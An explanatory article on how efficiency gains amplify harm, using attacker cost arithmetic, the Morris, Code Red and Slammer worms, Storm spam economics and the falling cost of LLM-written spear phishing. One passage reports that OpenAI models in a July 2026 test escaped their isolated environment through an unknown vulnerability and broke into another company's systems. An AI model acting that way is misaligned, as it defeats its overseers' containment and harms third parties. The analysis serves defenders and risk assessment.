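# How general efficiency gains amplify harm that a system already does

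## What it means for an efficiency gain to amplify harm

A system that does some harm often does more of it once it becomes faster, cheaper or easier to run, even if it gains no new abilities. An efficiency gain reduces the money, time or labour needed for something the system could already do. Amplification is the resulting increase in total harm when the system acts more often or faster, without any new kind of harmful act. Computer worms and spam are early examples. Amplification is now a practical question for people who test AI models, because the models keep getting cheaper and faster as well as more capable.

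Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, sells an almost pure example of such a gain. According to its documentation page *Fast mode*, customers can pay more to have the same model write its output up to 2.5 times as fast, with no change to its intelligence or capabilities. Suppose a program built on the model takes 100 actions an hour, and one action in a thousand deletes a file the owner wanted to keep (both numbers are invented). The owner loses a file every ten hours at the ordinary speed and every four hours at 2.5 times that speed, even though the program is no more likely to delete a wanted file on any given action.

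A job of 1,000 actions loses one file on average at either speed, so the total loss grows only if the owner uses the time saved to run more work. Even then, the loss is unlikely to grow by the full factor of 2.5, because the setting speeds up only the writing of output. If writing takes half of the time per action and waiting for other software takes the other half, the time per action falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/2.5 = 0.7, and the program gets through about 1.4 times as many actions an hour. Waiting is then the bottleneck, the slowest step, which limits how much the whole process can produce.

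The program in this example is an AI agent. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for general-purpose AI systems that act independently, use tools and interact with their surroundings to achieve goals. An agent's mistakes can do more damage than errors in a text that somebody reads before using it, because people have fewer chances to intervene, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. A faster agent also leaves them less time to act on each chance.

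### Terms from computer security

Most of the older evidence on amplification comes from computer security, where repeating an act can take almost no effort. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use; NIST, the US standards agency, also applies the word to weaknesses in an organisation's procedures. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects only machines whose owners install it.

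A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another across a network. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, defines a botnet as a collection of computers compromised by malicious code and controlled across a network. Its controller can use all the computers at once, for instance to send spam. Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. Developers fuzz their own software to find and fix flaws, but attackers can also fuzz it to find flaws to exploit.

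An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers typically set tasks and report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the model completes the task. In security, the tasks are often "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must break into a small isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Even a success rate as low as 10% can be dangerous if an attacker can make many attempts.

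### More able, or merely faster

Capability uplift lets an actor do something they couldn't do before, while throughput uplift lets them do something they could already do faster or more often. Both terms come from a Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025). *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* describes capability uplift as an improvement in skills that enables more actors to launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift as an increase in the scale and speed of attacks.

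Whether a tool gives throughput uplift or capability uplift depends on who uses it, and one tool can give both at once. Rodriguez and colleagues use the example of searching for an unknown vulnerability, which can take an expert months. If AI automates part of that search, a team that already employs such experts gets throughput uplift because it finds more flaws in a year, while a group that could never have hired them may get capability uplift by finding its first. According to the DeepMind study, the main danger is that attackers will need fewer resources for the stages of an attack that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on rare skill.

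How much of the danger is of each kind remains in dispute. For biological and chemical weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experienced malicious actors more efficient or mainly enable novices. For cyberattacks, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI mainly added speed and scale. They had tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hard ones. Their conclusion reflects the AI available at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal tests had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their isolated environment and had then broken into another company's systems.

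Throughput uplift, which helps people do more of what they can already do, can be dangerous on its own. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* is a 2026 guide to testing AI models from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. It treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and as significantly dangerous when it either lets more people do the harm or substantially increases the harm's speed, scale, reliability or concealment. A tester who checks only whether a model can do something new will miss these increases.

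### A simple accounting

The effect of an efficiency gain is easier to follow with a small piece of arithmetic:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The maximum number of attempts is the smallest of three numbers: the budget divided by the cost per attempt, the time available divided by the time per attempt, and the number of targets. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an attacker has $1,000 and no time constraint, makes one attempt per target, and succeeds 1% of the time.

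| Cost per attempt | Targets available | Attempts made | Expected successes | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | unlimited | 100 | 1 | $1,000 |
| $1 | unlimited | 1,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| $1 | 200 | 200 | 2 | $200 |

The cost per attempt falls tenfold in both the second and third rows. The harm also grows tenfold when targets are unlimited, but it only doubles when there are 200, because the attacker runs out of targets with $800 unspent. The expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, is $100 in both rows, so an analyst cannot tell from that figure alone how much harm to expect.

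A gain in speed can even reduce the harm if it makes each attempt more expensive. If the attacker had paid $20 for an attempt that took half the time, the $1,000 would have bought 50 attempts, which would have produced half a success on average. Paying for speed makes sense for someone with little time and money to spare. An efficiency gain therefore amplifies harm to the extent that it loosens the constraint that was limiting the harm, and only until another constraint limits it instead.

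The bottleneck in an attack can lie well outside its technical part. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the example of stolen bank passwords. They may be easy to steal in bulk, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them. The thief therefore needs a "money mule" who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule can handle one or two transfers at most, so recruiting mules limits how much thieves can steal. A tool that doubled the supply of stolen passwords would mostly add to a stock that thieves already cannot use, and Herley takes the very low asking prices for stolen credentials as a sign of this.

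How costs grow with the number of targets matters as much as their level. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper on the same economics, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of users attacked, from attacks that need some effort for each user. Spam is scalable, but a confidence trick that requires a long correspondence with each victim costs twice as much when the number of victims doubles. Automating the correspondence would make the trick scalable, a much larger change than reducing the cost of each letter.

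### How far to trust the arithmetic

The formula is a bookkeeping aid, and nobody has validated it as a model for predicting losses. It also makes at least one questionable implicit assumption, that the other factors stay constant when the number of attempts changes. An attacker who picks the easiest targets first will do worse with the later ones. If the first 100 attempts succeed 1% of the time and the next 900 succeed 0.1% of the time, the 1,000 attempts bring 1.9 successes instead of the ten expected at a constant 1% rate. Large attacks are also conspicuous, as Herley notes, and attract competitors and more effort from defenders.

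The closest published relative of this accounting is considerably more elaborate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each one multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success, which gives an expected annual loss in dollars. They then compare the result with a baseline, here a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. (The risk that a model adds to a stated baseline is its marginal risk.) They call the ratio between the two chances of success "efficacy uplift". "Volume uplift" is the corresponding ratio for the total number of attempts:

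volume uplift = (attempts per actor × actors, with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor × actors, at baseline)

Volume uplift is broader than throughput uplift because it rises both when existing attackers try more often and when new attackers join. Some of the new attackers may be people who could not have attacked without the model, and for them the help is capability uplift.

In these models, no single factor drove the increase in risk across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker were not the largest contributor in any of them. The reasons given were other bottlenecks, namely the greater risk of police detection for attackers who try more often and a lack of infrastructure for many more attacks. The evidence for this finding is limited because human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts estimated it for the other eight. Where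 the two could be compared, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk than the language models did, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### When "more" starts to look like "new"

The definition of amplification excludes new kinds of harmful act, but in practice that boundary is blurred. Many attacks are technically possible but rarely happen because they cost more than they bring in. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Herley, 2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from pets' names. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley's condition for a worthwhile attack is E{G} − C > 0, meaning that the average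 gain over all attacks, including failures, must exceed the average cost. Herley regards cost as the main restraint on attackers, since everyone would continuously face any attack that really cost nothing.

When the cost falls far enough, that difference changes sign. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) uses a toy model in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers concentrate on the popular one. With invented prices, if the profit is $1 per user, attacking the small program brings in $10,000, and an exploit that costs $50,000 to develop loses the attacker $40,000. If the development cost falls to $5,000, the same attack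 earns $5,000, and the program's users, who had not been attacked before, become targets.

This calculation holds even when the tools are unreliable, because attackers can tolerate a failure rate that a hospital or a bank could not. If a language model reports flaws that do not exist and a tenth of the attempted exploits fail as a result, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value, as Carlini and colleagues observe.

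When each attempt takes less effort, more targets are also worth trying. In Herley's analysis, an attacker who must spend effort on each victim has to tell the profitable ones from the rest in advance. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the attacker needs a selection method that picks out profitable people 500 times as readily as unprofitable ones. That is far more demanding than breast-cancer screening by mammogram, where the comparable ratio is about 14.5. If each attack takes a hundredth of the effort and the gain per success stays the same, one success in 2,000 is enough. The required ratio then drops from 500 to 5, which makes the attack feasible with quite crude guesses about who is profitable.

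Ratios cannot measure an increase in harm when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues mention amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, which presumably does not happen at present. A workable test for such cases is to ask whether the same actor could have carried out the same act earlier by spending more. If so, the cause is an efficiency gain, even if the result looks new to its victims. If no realistic sum would have been enough, the actor has received capability uplift.

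### The other side of the ledger

Defenders usually get the cheaper tool too. Suppose the improvement that cut the cost of an attempt from $10 to $1 also helps defenders find and patch flaws, so the chance of success falls from 1% to 0.1%. The attacker's 1,000 attempts then produce one success on average, as the original 100 did. If defenders benefit less and the chance falls only to 0.5%, the attempts produce five. An analyst who considers only the attacker's costs will forecast ten in both cases.

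Murray and colleagues left the defenders' response out of their models, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may be right, but it is an assumption about behaviour and needs its own evidence. CSIS asks evaluators to report whether a capability may also strengthen the defence, and gives an example from the July 2026 break-in. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had entered, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. This speed doesn't prevent an intrusion, but it can reduce the harm per success if it gives the intruder less time to work.

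Defenders can also raise the attacker's costs again. Herley discusses a small charge for sending e-mail and decoy bank accounts that waste a thief's effort. In the invented example, a measure that increased the cost of each attempt from $1 to $5 would cut the attacker's attempts from 1,000 to 200 and the expected successes from ten to two.

The same analysis applies to defenders' work, including its bottlenecks. A tool that finds flaws ten times faster helps little if one engineer still has to write and test every repair. Attackers can benefit from a more efficient method on their next attempt, but a patch doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it.

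## Computer worms and the speed of spread, 1988 to 2003

Every machine that a worm infects starts attacking others, so the number of attempts grows with the number of infections. The attacker in the earlier arithmetic had to pay for each attempt, but a worm's author pays only for the first copy, because the owners of infected machines unwittingly supply the computing power and network connections for the rest. A gain in speed therefore compounds. In four hours, a worm that doubles every hour grows from one copy to 16, while one that doubles every half-hour grows to 256.

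The Morris worm of 1988, the first to cause widespread disruption, did its damage because its author misjudged how often it would copy itself. According to the appeal ruling, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wanted to expose weak security with a program that would spread widely but take up little computing time. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself even if the answer was yes, in case defenders had faked it. Morris underestimated how often the check would take place, and copies piled up until machines crashed or stopped responding. The clogged network also delayed an anonymous message from Morris and a friend explaining how to stop the worm.

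The worm destroyed no files and revealed no passwords, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors. The harm was lost processing time and the work of restoring machines, which took about two days at most sites. Press accounts put the number of infected computers at 6,000, a tenth of the Internet at the time, but that figure is shaky because it was extrapolated from an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT had the worm. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

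### Code Red and Slammer

Two later worms, Code Red (2001) and Slammer (2003), come close to a natural experiment in speed. Both chose Internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever machine they found there. Both exploited flaws in Microsoft server software for which a patch already existed. The figures below come mainly from *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

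| | Code Red (second version) | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Main outbreak | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Reported doubling time | about 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Scans per second from each infected machine | about 11 | about 4,000 at first |
| Machines infected | more than 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| What limited each copy | waiting for replies | network capacity |
| Time since the patch came out | 23 days | about six months |

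A scan is an attempt to reach the machine at one address. Code Red had to open a connection before it could send itself, and most addresses picked at random never answer. Each copy tried about a hundred addresses at once but spent nearly all its time waiting for replies or timeouts. Slammer didn't have to wait for a reply, because the whole worm fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, therefore limited how fast an infected machine could send copies. At 404 bytes per packet, 4,000 scans a second come to about 13 megabits a second, well within the reach of a server in 2003.

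Slammer did its damage through traffic alone, as it carried no instructions to delete, steal or alter anything. Most sites in trouble had in effect cut themselves off, because one infected machine could send more than the site's outgoing connection could carry. Moore and colleagues list cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash-machine network and an outage of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. The formula for expected harm in the previous section counts only successful attempts, so it leaves out the harm from Slammer's failed attempts, which also used up bandwidth.

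The worm's own scanning traffic soon slowed it. After about three minutes, infected machines were together sending more than 55 million scans a second, and many networks had no capacity for more. Across 75,000 machines, that is about 730 scans a second each, less than a fifth of the early average. Code Red spread more slowly but infected almost five times as many machines, because more machines had the flaw it used.

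### Sixteen doublings

A worm that starts on one machine reaches 75,000 machines after log₂ 75,000 ≈ 16.2 doublings. This takes about 2.3 minutes if the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds, and ten hours if it doubles every 37 minutes.

Both results are lower bounds for the given doubling times, because growth slows as targets run out. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described Code Red's spread with an equation long familiar from the study of epidemics:

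da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and *K* is the number of new machines that each infected one finds per hour at the start, about 1.8 for Code Red. While *a* is small, growth is exponential. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the scans that reach a vulnerable machine hit one that already has the worm, so each copy spreads at half its early rate. At 90%, each copy spreads at a tenth of its early rate. The equation leaves out bandwidth limits, which also slowed Slammer. Slammer still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, far sooner than Code Red could have.

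The published doubling times are probably too long. In this equation, the early doubling time is ln 2 ÷ K (about 0.69 ÷ K). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the first analysis of the outbreak by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, estimated that each copy of Slammer infected about seven machines a minute in the early phase, which implies a doubling every 5.9 seconds. For Code Red, the curve that Moore, Shannon and Brown compared with their data has a *K* of 1.6 per hour, which implies a doubling every 26 minutes. The reported 8.5 seconds and 37 minutes match 1 ÷ K, the time that one copy needs to find one new machine. With the shorter times, the 16 doublings take 1.6 minutes for Slammer and seven hours for Code Red. With either set of times, Slammer spread about 260 times as fast as Code Red.

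### Time to react and time to prepare

Code Red spread slowly enough to give people some time to respond. If a team took half an hour to recognise and block the worm, the number of infected machines would roughly double. Slammer infected nearly all its targets within ten minutes. Many sites began filtering its packets within an hour, which was fast for the time, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters came long after almost every susceptible machine was infected.

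The late filters still helped, since they removed the traffic that was causing the damage. They were also unusually easy to apply, because Slammer's packets were simple to recognise and used a port that carried little important traffic. If the worm had used the same port as web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic.

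Owners had about six months to install the patch for Slammer's flaw, which Microsoft released before the flaw became public in July 2002. That was roughly eight times as long as they had for Code Red's flaw. Slammer's speed left no time to react, but it doesn't explain why at least 75,000 machines still lacked the patch. One likely reason is the workload. A manager at the security company Symantec told IT World Canada in 2003 that there were more than 6,000 known vulnerabilities to keep up with.

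Code Red's first outbreak was widely publicised and gave owners a strong reason to patch, but a large share of the vulnerable machines were still open to attack nearly two weeks later. The worm stopped spreading at the end of 19 July 2001, as programmed, and started again on 1 August. From its slower growth the second time, Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in between. The number of infected addresses fell less, from 359,000 on the first day of the first outbreak to about 275,000 on the first day of the second. On 19 July, scans were so frequent that many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

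### A forecast, and what to publish

Researchers had predicted fast worms. In August 2001, weeks after Code Red, Science News reported a warning by Nicholas Weaver, a graduate student at Berkeley, that a worm could reach all vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. A year later, Weaver, Stuart Staniford and Vern Paxson published a fuller forecast that one kind of worm could attack most vulnerable targets in well under an hour, possibly less than 15 minutes, and that another could do so in tens of seconds, too fast for people to respond.

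Slammer appeared five months after that paper. Staniford told IT World Canada that it had "pretty much achieved" the speed of the slower kind, although it used none of the paper's proposed methods for choosing targets. Staniford had thought of Code Red, at about 4,000 bytes, as a small worm, and admitted to "a little failure of the imagination" about one as small as Slammer, at 376 bytes. The paper had therefore forecast the speed correctly but was largely wrong about how a worm would reach it. Yet one of its own simulations had shown that a tenfold increase in scanning rate alone would cut the time a worm like Code Red needed to infect 300,000 machines to under an hour.

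All three forecasters also worked on the Slammer studies and so helped to judge their own prediction, but the worm's timing comes from network measurements. No such measurements support the faster forecast. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford, Moore and colleagues used a simulation to shorten that forecast from 30 seconds to about half a second for infecting 95% of a million machines.

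The three authors had debated hard over how much to print in 2002. According to Staniford, they asked of each paragraph whether it would help defenders more than attackers. They decided against a purely general warning because "People won't take you seriously without enough detail." Weaver had similarly justified the 2001 essay (summary reproduced in Oblomovka's *New jargon*, 2001) by saying that defenders need to understand a threat before they can build better defences.

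Messmer (2002), in *Researchers predict worm that eats the Internet in 15 minutes*, quoted a spokesman for the antivirus company Kaspersky Labs who called the Berkeley researchers "half-guilty" for any such worm that appeared. The spokesman said Kaspersky had predicted the same technology two years earlier but kept quiet to avoid giving virus writers ideas. A researcher at F-Secure, another antivirus company, expected the paper to make such a worm more likely.

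Slammer doesn't settle the argument. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), the magazine version of the Slammer article, reports that much of the worm's code came from a published exploit. That exploit clearly helped the attacker, but it was working attack code for this particular flaw, which is far more specific help than a forecast. Nobody has identified the worm's author, so it is unknown whether that person had read the 2002 paper. The warning had not helped defenders much by January 2003 either, since no automatic defence stopped the worm.

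### Efficiency or design

Slammer was a different program that used a different flaw, so the comparison with Code Red doesn't isolate speed. A rough calculation can test how much of the difference came from scanning faster. If a worm picks addresses at random, its early growth should be:

new machines per second, per copy = scans per second × vulnerable machines ÷ possible addresses

The Internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses. At 4,000 scans a second, with 75,000 vulnerable machines, each copy of Slammer would find 4.2 new machines a minute, compared with the measured seven. At 11 scans a second, with 359,000 vulnerable machines, each copy of Code Red would find 3.3 an hour, compared with the 1.6 to 1.8 that researchers fitted to the data. Both estimates are within roughly a factor of two, which is reasonable for such crude inputs, especially as 75,000 is a minimum. Slammer scanned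 about 360 times as fast as Code Red and had about a fifth as many targets, which is enough to explain its growth without a better method of choosing targets. Its targeting was in fact rather poor, because mistakes in its random-number generator meant that many copies could never reach large parts of the Internet.

The higher scanning rate was an efficiency gain, but it came from a difference in design. The flaw that Slammer used happened to let a single packet infect a machine. Moore and colleagues warned, however, that other small worms could reach a similar speed with more programming effort. They also expected fast scanning to make less popular software worth attacking. A random scan seldom finds one of 20,000 vulnerable machines, and attackers had paid little attention to groups that small, but at Slammer's rate a worm could infect them all in under an hour. In 2004 a worm called Witty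 spread through a vulnerable population of only about 12,000 machines.

Code Red itself offers a better-controlled comparison. The first version, released on 12 July 2001, had a flaw that made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies repeated the work of old ones and hardly added to the spread. In the second version, released a week later, each copy generated its own list. CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms*, an overview by the Internet research centre that tracked the outbreak, calls this a "seemingly minor change" and describes the versions as otherwise identical. Staniford and colleagues mention two further differences in what the worm did to websites, but neither would have made it spread faster. The first version caused very little damage, while the second used the same vulnerability to infect 359,000 machines in 14 hours, even though owners had had another week to install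 the patch.

The second version also crashed some routers, modems and printers that it could not infect, when its scans reached them. This kind of failure was new to the devices' owners. The first version could presumably have caused it too, but its copies kept scanning the same addresses and would have reached few such devices.

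## Spam botnets and the cost of one more attempt, 2003 to 2012

A confidence trick that works once in 100,000 tries would never support a street criminal. In *Secrets and Lies* (2000), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that such a trick can be profitable on a network, where a computer makes the attempts and might find a couple of dozen victims a day. Automation therefore makes attacks with tiny returns worthwhile, including many too marginal to notice in the physical world. Schneier added that only the first attacker needs skill, because everyone else can run the same software.

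The argument depends on the cost of each try. At a tenth of a cent each, 100,000 tries cost $100, so the trick is profitable only if they bring in more than $100 from victims. Spam later gave researchers a chance to measure both the cost and the income.

### Hijacked computers for rent

Spammers turned to botnets largely because mail providers had begun to refuse messages from addresses known for spam, and a campaign to close badly secured mail relays had removed another way to send it. Hijacking other people's computers gave spammers machines with no record of sending spam. *The Convergence of Internet Security*, a set of slides on a University of Auckland website, puts the growth of spam botnets in late 2004 at 30,000 machines a day.

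Spammers needed many machines because most didn't stay off blacklists for long. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) followed about 41,000 hijacked computers that were sending spam and found that 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point. Half of those added during the study were listed within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions. Many mail systems ignored such lists, however, so a listed machine could still deliver some spam.

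Running a botnet became a separate business. Around 2000, a spammer might have handled everything from sending the e-mail to customer service. According to Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues in *Click Trajectories* (2011), botnet operators a decade later commonly rented their machines to spammers on contract. Anecdotal reports from 2008 put the retail price of spam delivery at a little under $80 per million messages, or $0.00008 each. Advertising by post cost at least $250 per thousand letters, about 3,000 times as much per attempt.

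Sending spam cost a botnet's operator even less than it cost customers, who paid the retail price to rent the botnet. The operator had to pay for programmers and some servers, but the owners of the hijacked machines paid for the hardware, electricity and network connections, so one more message cost the operator almost nothing.

### What 350 million messages earned

Kanich's team wanted to know how often spam leads to a sale, and concluded that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer". To avoid sending any spam themselves, the researchers infiltrated Storm, a large botnet that was already sending spam. Storm's master servers issued orders, its proxy machines passed them on, and its worker machines sent the messages. The team ran eight infected machines as proxies in a controlled environment. As orders passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the web links in the messages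 with links to their own sites.

Storm's workers sent the same spam to the same people as they would have anyway, but anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. On the copy of an online pharmacy, visitors could fill a shopping cart. When they clicked "Checkout", the site recorded the cart and showed an error page, so nobody paid. The researchers also had to exclude visits by automated programs, many of them run by other people studying spam.

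The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, with messages going out on 19 of them.

| Stage | Number | Messages sent for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 1 |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 4.2 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | about 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | about 12.4 million |

The sales rate was 28 ÷ 347,590,389, or about 0.000008%. The 28 carts totaled $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. Spammers who advertise for an online shop usually keep only a commission. If the commission was half, as Kanich and colleagues assumed, the sender earned $3.93 per million messages.

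A spammer who rented the botnet at $80 per million messages would have lost heavily. Sending the messages would have cost almost $28,000, or about $990 for each sale of roughly $100. Direct-mail advertisers paid about $12 per response, although a response isn't always a sale. Spam therefore cost far more per success than direct mail, even though each attempt cost thousands of times less. Sending more spam at that price would only have increased the loss.

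Storm kept sending pharmacy spam all the same. Kanich's team inferred that the botnet's operators were running the campaign themselves, and so did not pay the retail price. The pharmacy messages went to almost the same mix of e-mail providers as the messages that spread Storm itself, and addresses taken from infected computers turned up on the mailing lists for both. In that case the main expense was labour, which the researchers guessed at "two or three good programmers", and volume could pay for it:

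profit = messages × (revenue per message − cost per message) − fixed costs

Suppose the fixed costs were $300,000 a year (an invented figure) and sending cost nothing. At $3.93 in revenue per million messages, the operators would break even after about 76 billion messages. The team's proxies handled an estimated 1.5% of Storm's workers, which implies that Storm sent about 1.2 billion pharmacy messages on each active day. At that rate, it would have covered the year's costs in about two months.

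The study's revenue estimates are based on the same 1.5%. They come to about $7,000 a day on average, $9,500 on active days, and $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. With as many idle days as in the sample, the annual figure would be closer to $2.6 million. Both annual figures are far below the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM researcher had attributed to Storm's spam.

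All these figures rest on 28 clicks. A campaign with a true average of about 19 to 40 sales could plausibly have produced that count by chance. Some of the 28 might have changed their minds or had their cards declined, while others might have become repeat customers. The paper warns strongly against applying its rates to other campaigns and describes its estimates of annual revenue and profit as speculation. The counts of messages and visits are much more reliable than the revenue and profit estimates.

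Storm also used spam to recruit new machines. Two other campaigns in the study offered a fake program for viewing electronic postcards, and 541 people ran the harmless version that the researchers substituted, about one for every 230,000 messages. At that rate, the whole botnet would have added between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day. Like a worm, Storm used infected machines to infect others, but it could spread this way only as fast as people fell for the messages.

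Most of the harm to people other than the spammers came from messages that led to no sale. Mail servers accepted about three million of these for each attempted purchase. Better filters reduced each message's chance of success, but spammers could send more as long as the extra messages earned more than they cost to send. Kanich and colleagues list higher spam volume among the effects of filtering.

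### Attacks that scale and attacks that need an hour each

Storm's operators could double their mailing list without doubling their work, so their spam was a scalable attack. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research put the difference between scalable and non-scalable attacks into symbols in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people:

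scalable attack: C(2N) < 2 × C(N)

non-scalable attack: C(2N) = 2 × C(N)

Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million phishing e-mails takes hardly more time or money than sending five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reported from Herley's talk on the paper. (Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, or to get a harmful program onto the victim's computer. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient.)

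Herley calls the mass attacker Carl and the targeted attacker Klara. The reward of either is N × Y × V, where Y is the yield, the share of attacks that succeed, and V is the average value of a success. If both spend the same amount, Klara matches Carl's reward only if

Klara's yield ÷ Carl's yield ≥ (Carl's reach ÷ Klara's reach) × (Carl's value ÷ Klara's value)

Suppose Carl spends $2,800, about the value of the pharmacy campaign's sales, to reach 350 million people. If Klara needs an hour for each person and values her time at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the same sum pays for 386 attempts, so Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many people.

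Klara could try to make up the difference by being more convincing. If her victims were worth no more than Carl's, she would need 28 successes in 386 attempts (7.3%) to match the pharmacy campaign. That is difficult but possible, and it would earn her only the minimum wage. She could not match Storm's postcard campaigns. At the yield Herley quotes for them, 350 million messages would infect about 1,300 machines, more than three times the number of people she can reach.

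Experimental evidence suggests that personal messages fool more people, but not enough to make up for the smaller number an attacker can reach. Herley cites a study in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing e-mails and 72%, or 4.5 times as many, fell for targeted ones. The disadvantage in reach for Klara, the targeted attacker, is several orders of magnitude larger than that gain. Competition from mass attackers makes her position worse. They supply so many stolen passwords and hijacked computers that prices fall, while an hour of her work costs as much as before.

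A targeted attacker therefore has to find richer victims. This works only if value is concentrated in a few people and she can identify them before she spends the hour. Wealth and fame broadly meet both conditions, so attacks that require individual effort reach very few other people. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley offers this as a reason why many people who neglect basic precautions come to no harm.

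### When the hour becomes a fraction of a cent

This protection depends on the cost of the hour Klara spends on each message, and language models can now write one for far less. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a personalised e-mail at $0.002 to $0.004. At that rate, Klara's $2,800 would pay for 700,000 to 1.4 million messages instead of 386. Carl's advantage in reach would shrink from about 900,000 to one to between 250 and 500 to one, even if the model's messages were no more persuasive than Klara's.

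The change matters most for the choice of victims. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (an invented rate) and each takes an hour of work, Klara spends $7,250 per victim, so she has to target wealthy people or companies. At $0.004 per attempt, the writing costs $4 per victim, so almost anyone with a bank account might be worth a personal message.

Carl, by contrast, has little reason to personalise pharmacy spam. If personal messages raised his yield 4.5 times, each million would bring in about $27 more, but generating them would cost $2,000 to $4,000, at least 70 times that. Language models have made Klara's method vastly cheaper. Her attack is still strictly non-scalable under Herley's definition, because generating a million messages costs twice as much as generating half a million. But the cost per person is now so low that it no longer keeps most people from being targeted.

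These sums cover only the text. If Klara still had to spend an hour researching each person, a free e-mail would save her very little. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a tool that gathered public information about a person, wrote and sent the e-mail, and assessed whether the deception had worked. In a trial on 101 volunteers, the software could carry out the whole sequence, including the research that had made targeted attacks expensive. A trial of that size cannot show how such messages would fare if millions were sent and mail filters and recipients had time to adapt.

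The argument that more people are now worth targeting therefore depends mainly on the fall in cost, which is so large that the argument would still hold if the yield dropped considerably. With the invented figures above, a tenfold drop in yield, to one success in 10,000, would raise the cost of writing to only $40 per victim.

An earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), notes that manual phishing takes time and requires information about the target, a command of the target's language and skill in manipulating people. A fraudster who already has all three gets throughput uplift from a language model, while one who could not write a convincing sentence in the victim's language may get capability uplift.

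### The step that was hardest to replace

Spam made money only when somebody paid, and spammers depended on many other businesses to complete a sale. Levchenko and colleagues traced the whole path from e-mail to delivery. They collected almost a billion web addresses advertised in spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and grouped those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software by the sales programme behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each payment so that they could identify the bank that received it.

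Spammers had many alternatives for most of what they needed. They could use thousands of web-hosting companies and millions of hijacked machines, and replacing a server was quick and cheap. About 900 accredited companies could register a web address, though some tolerated spam less than others. The goods in the sample came from 13 suppliers, and the researchers presumed that many more existed.

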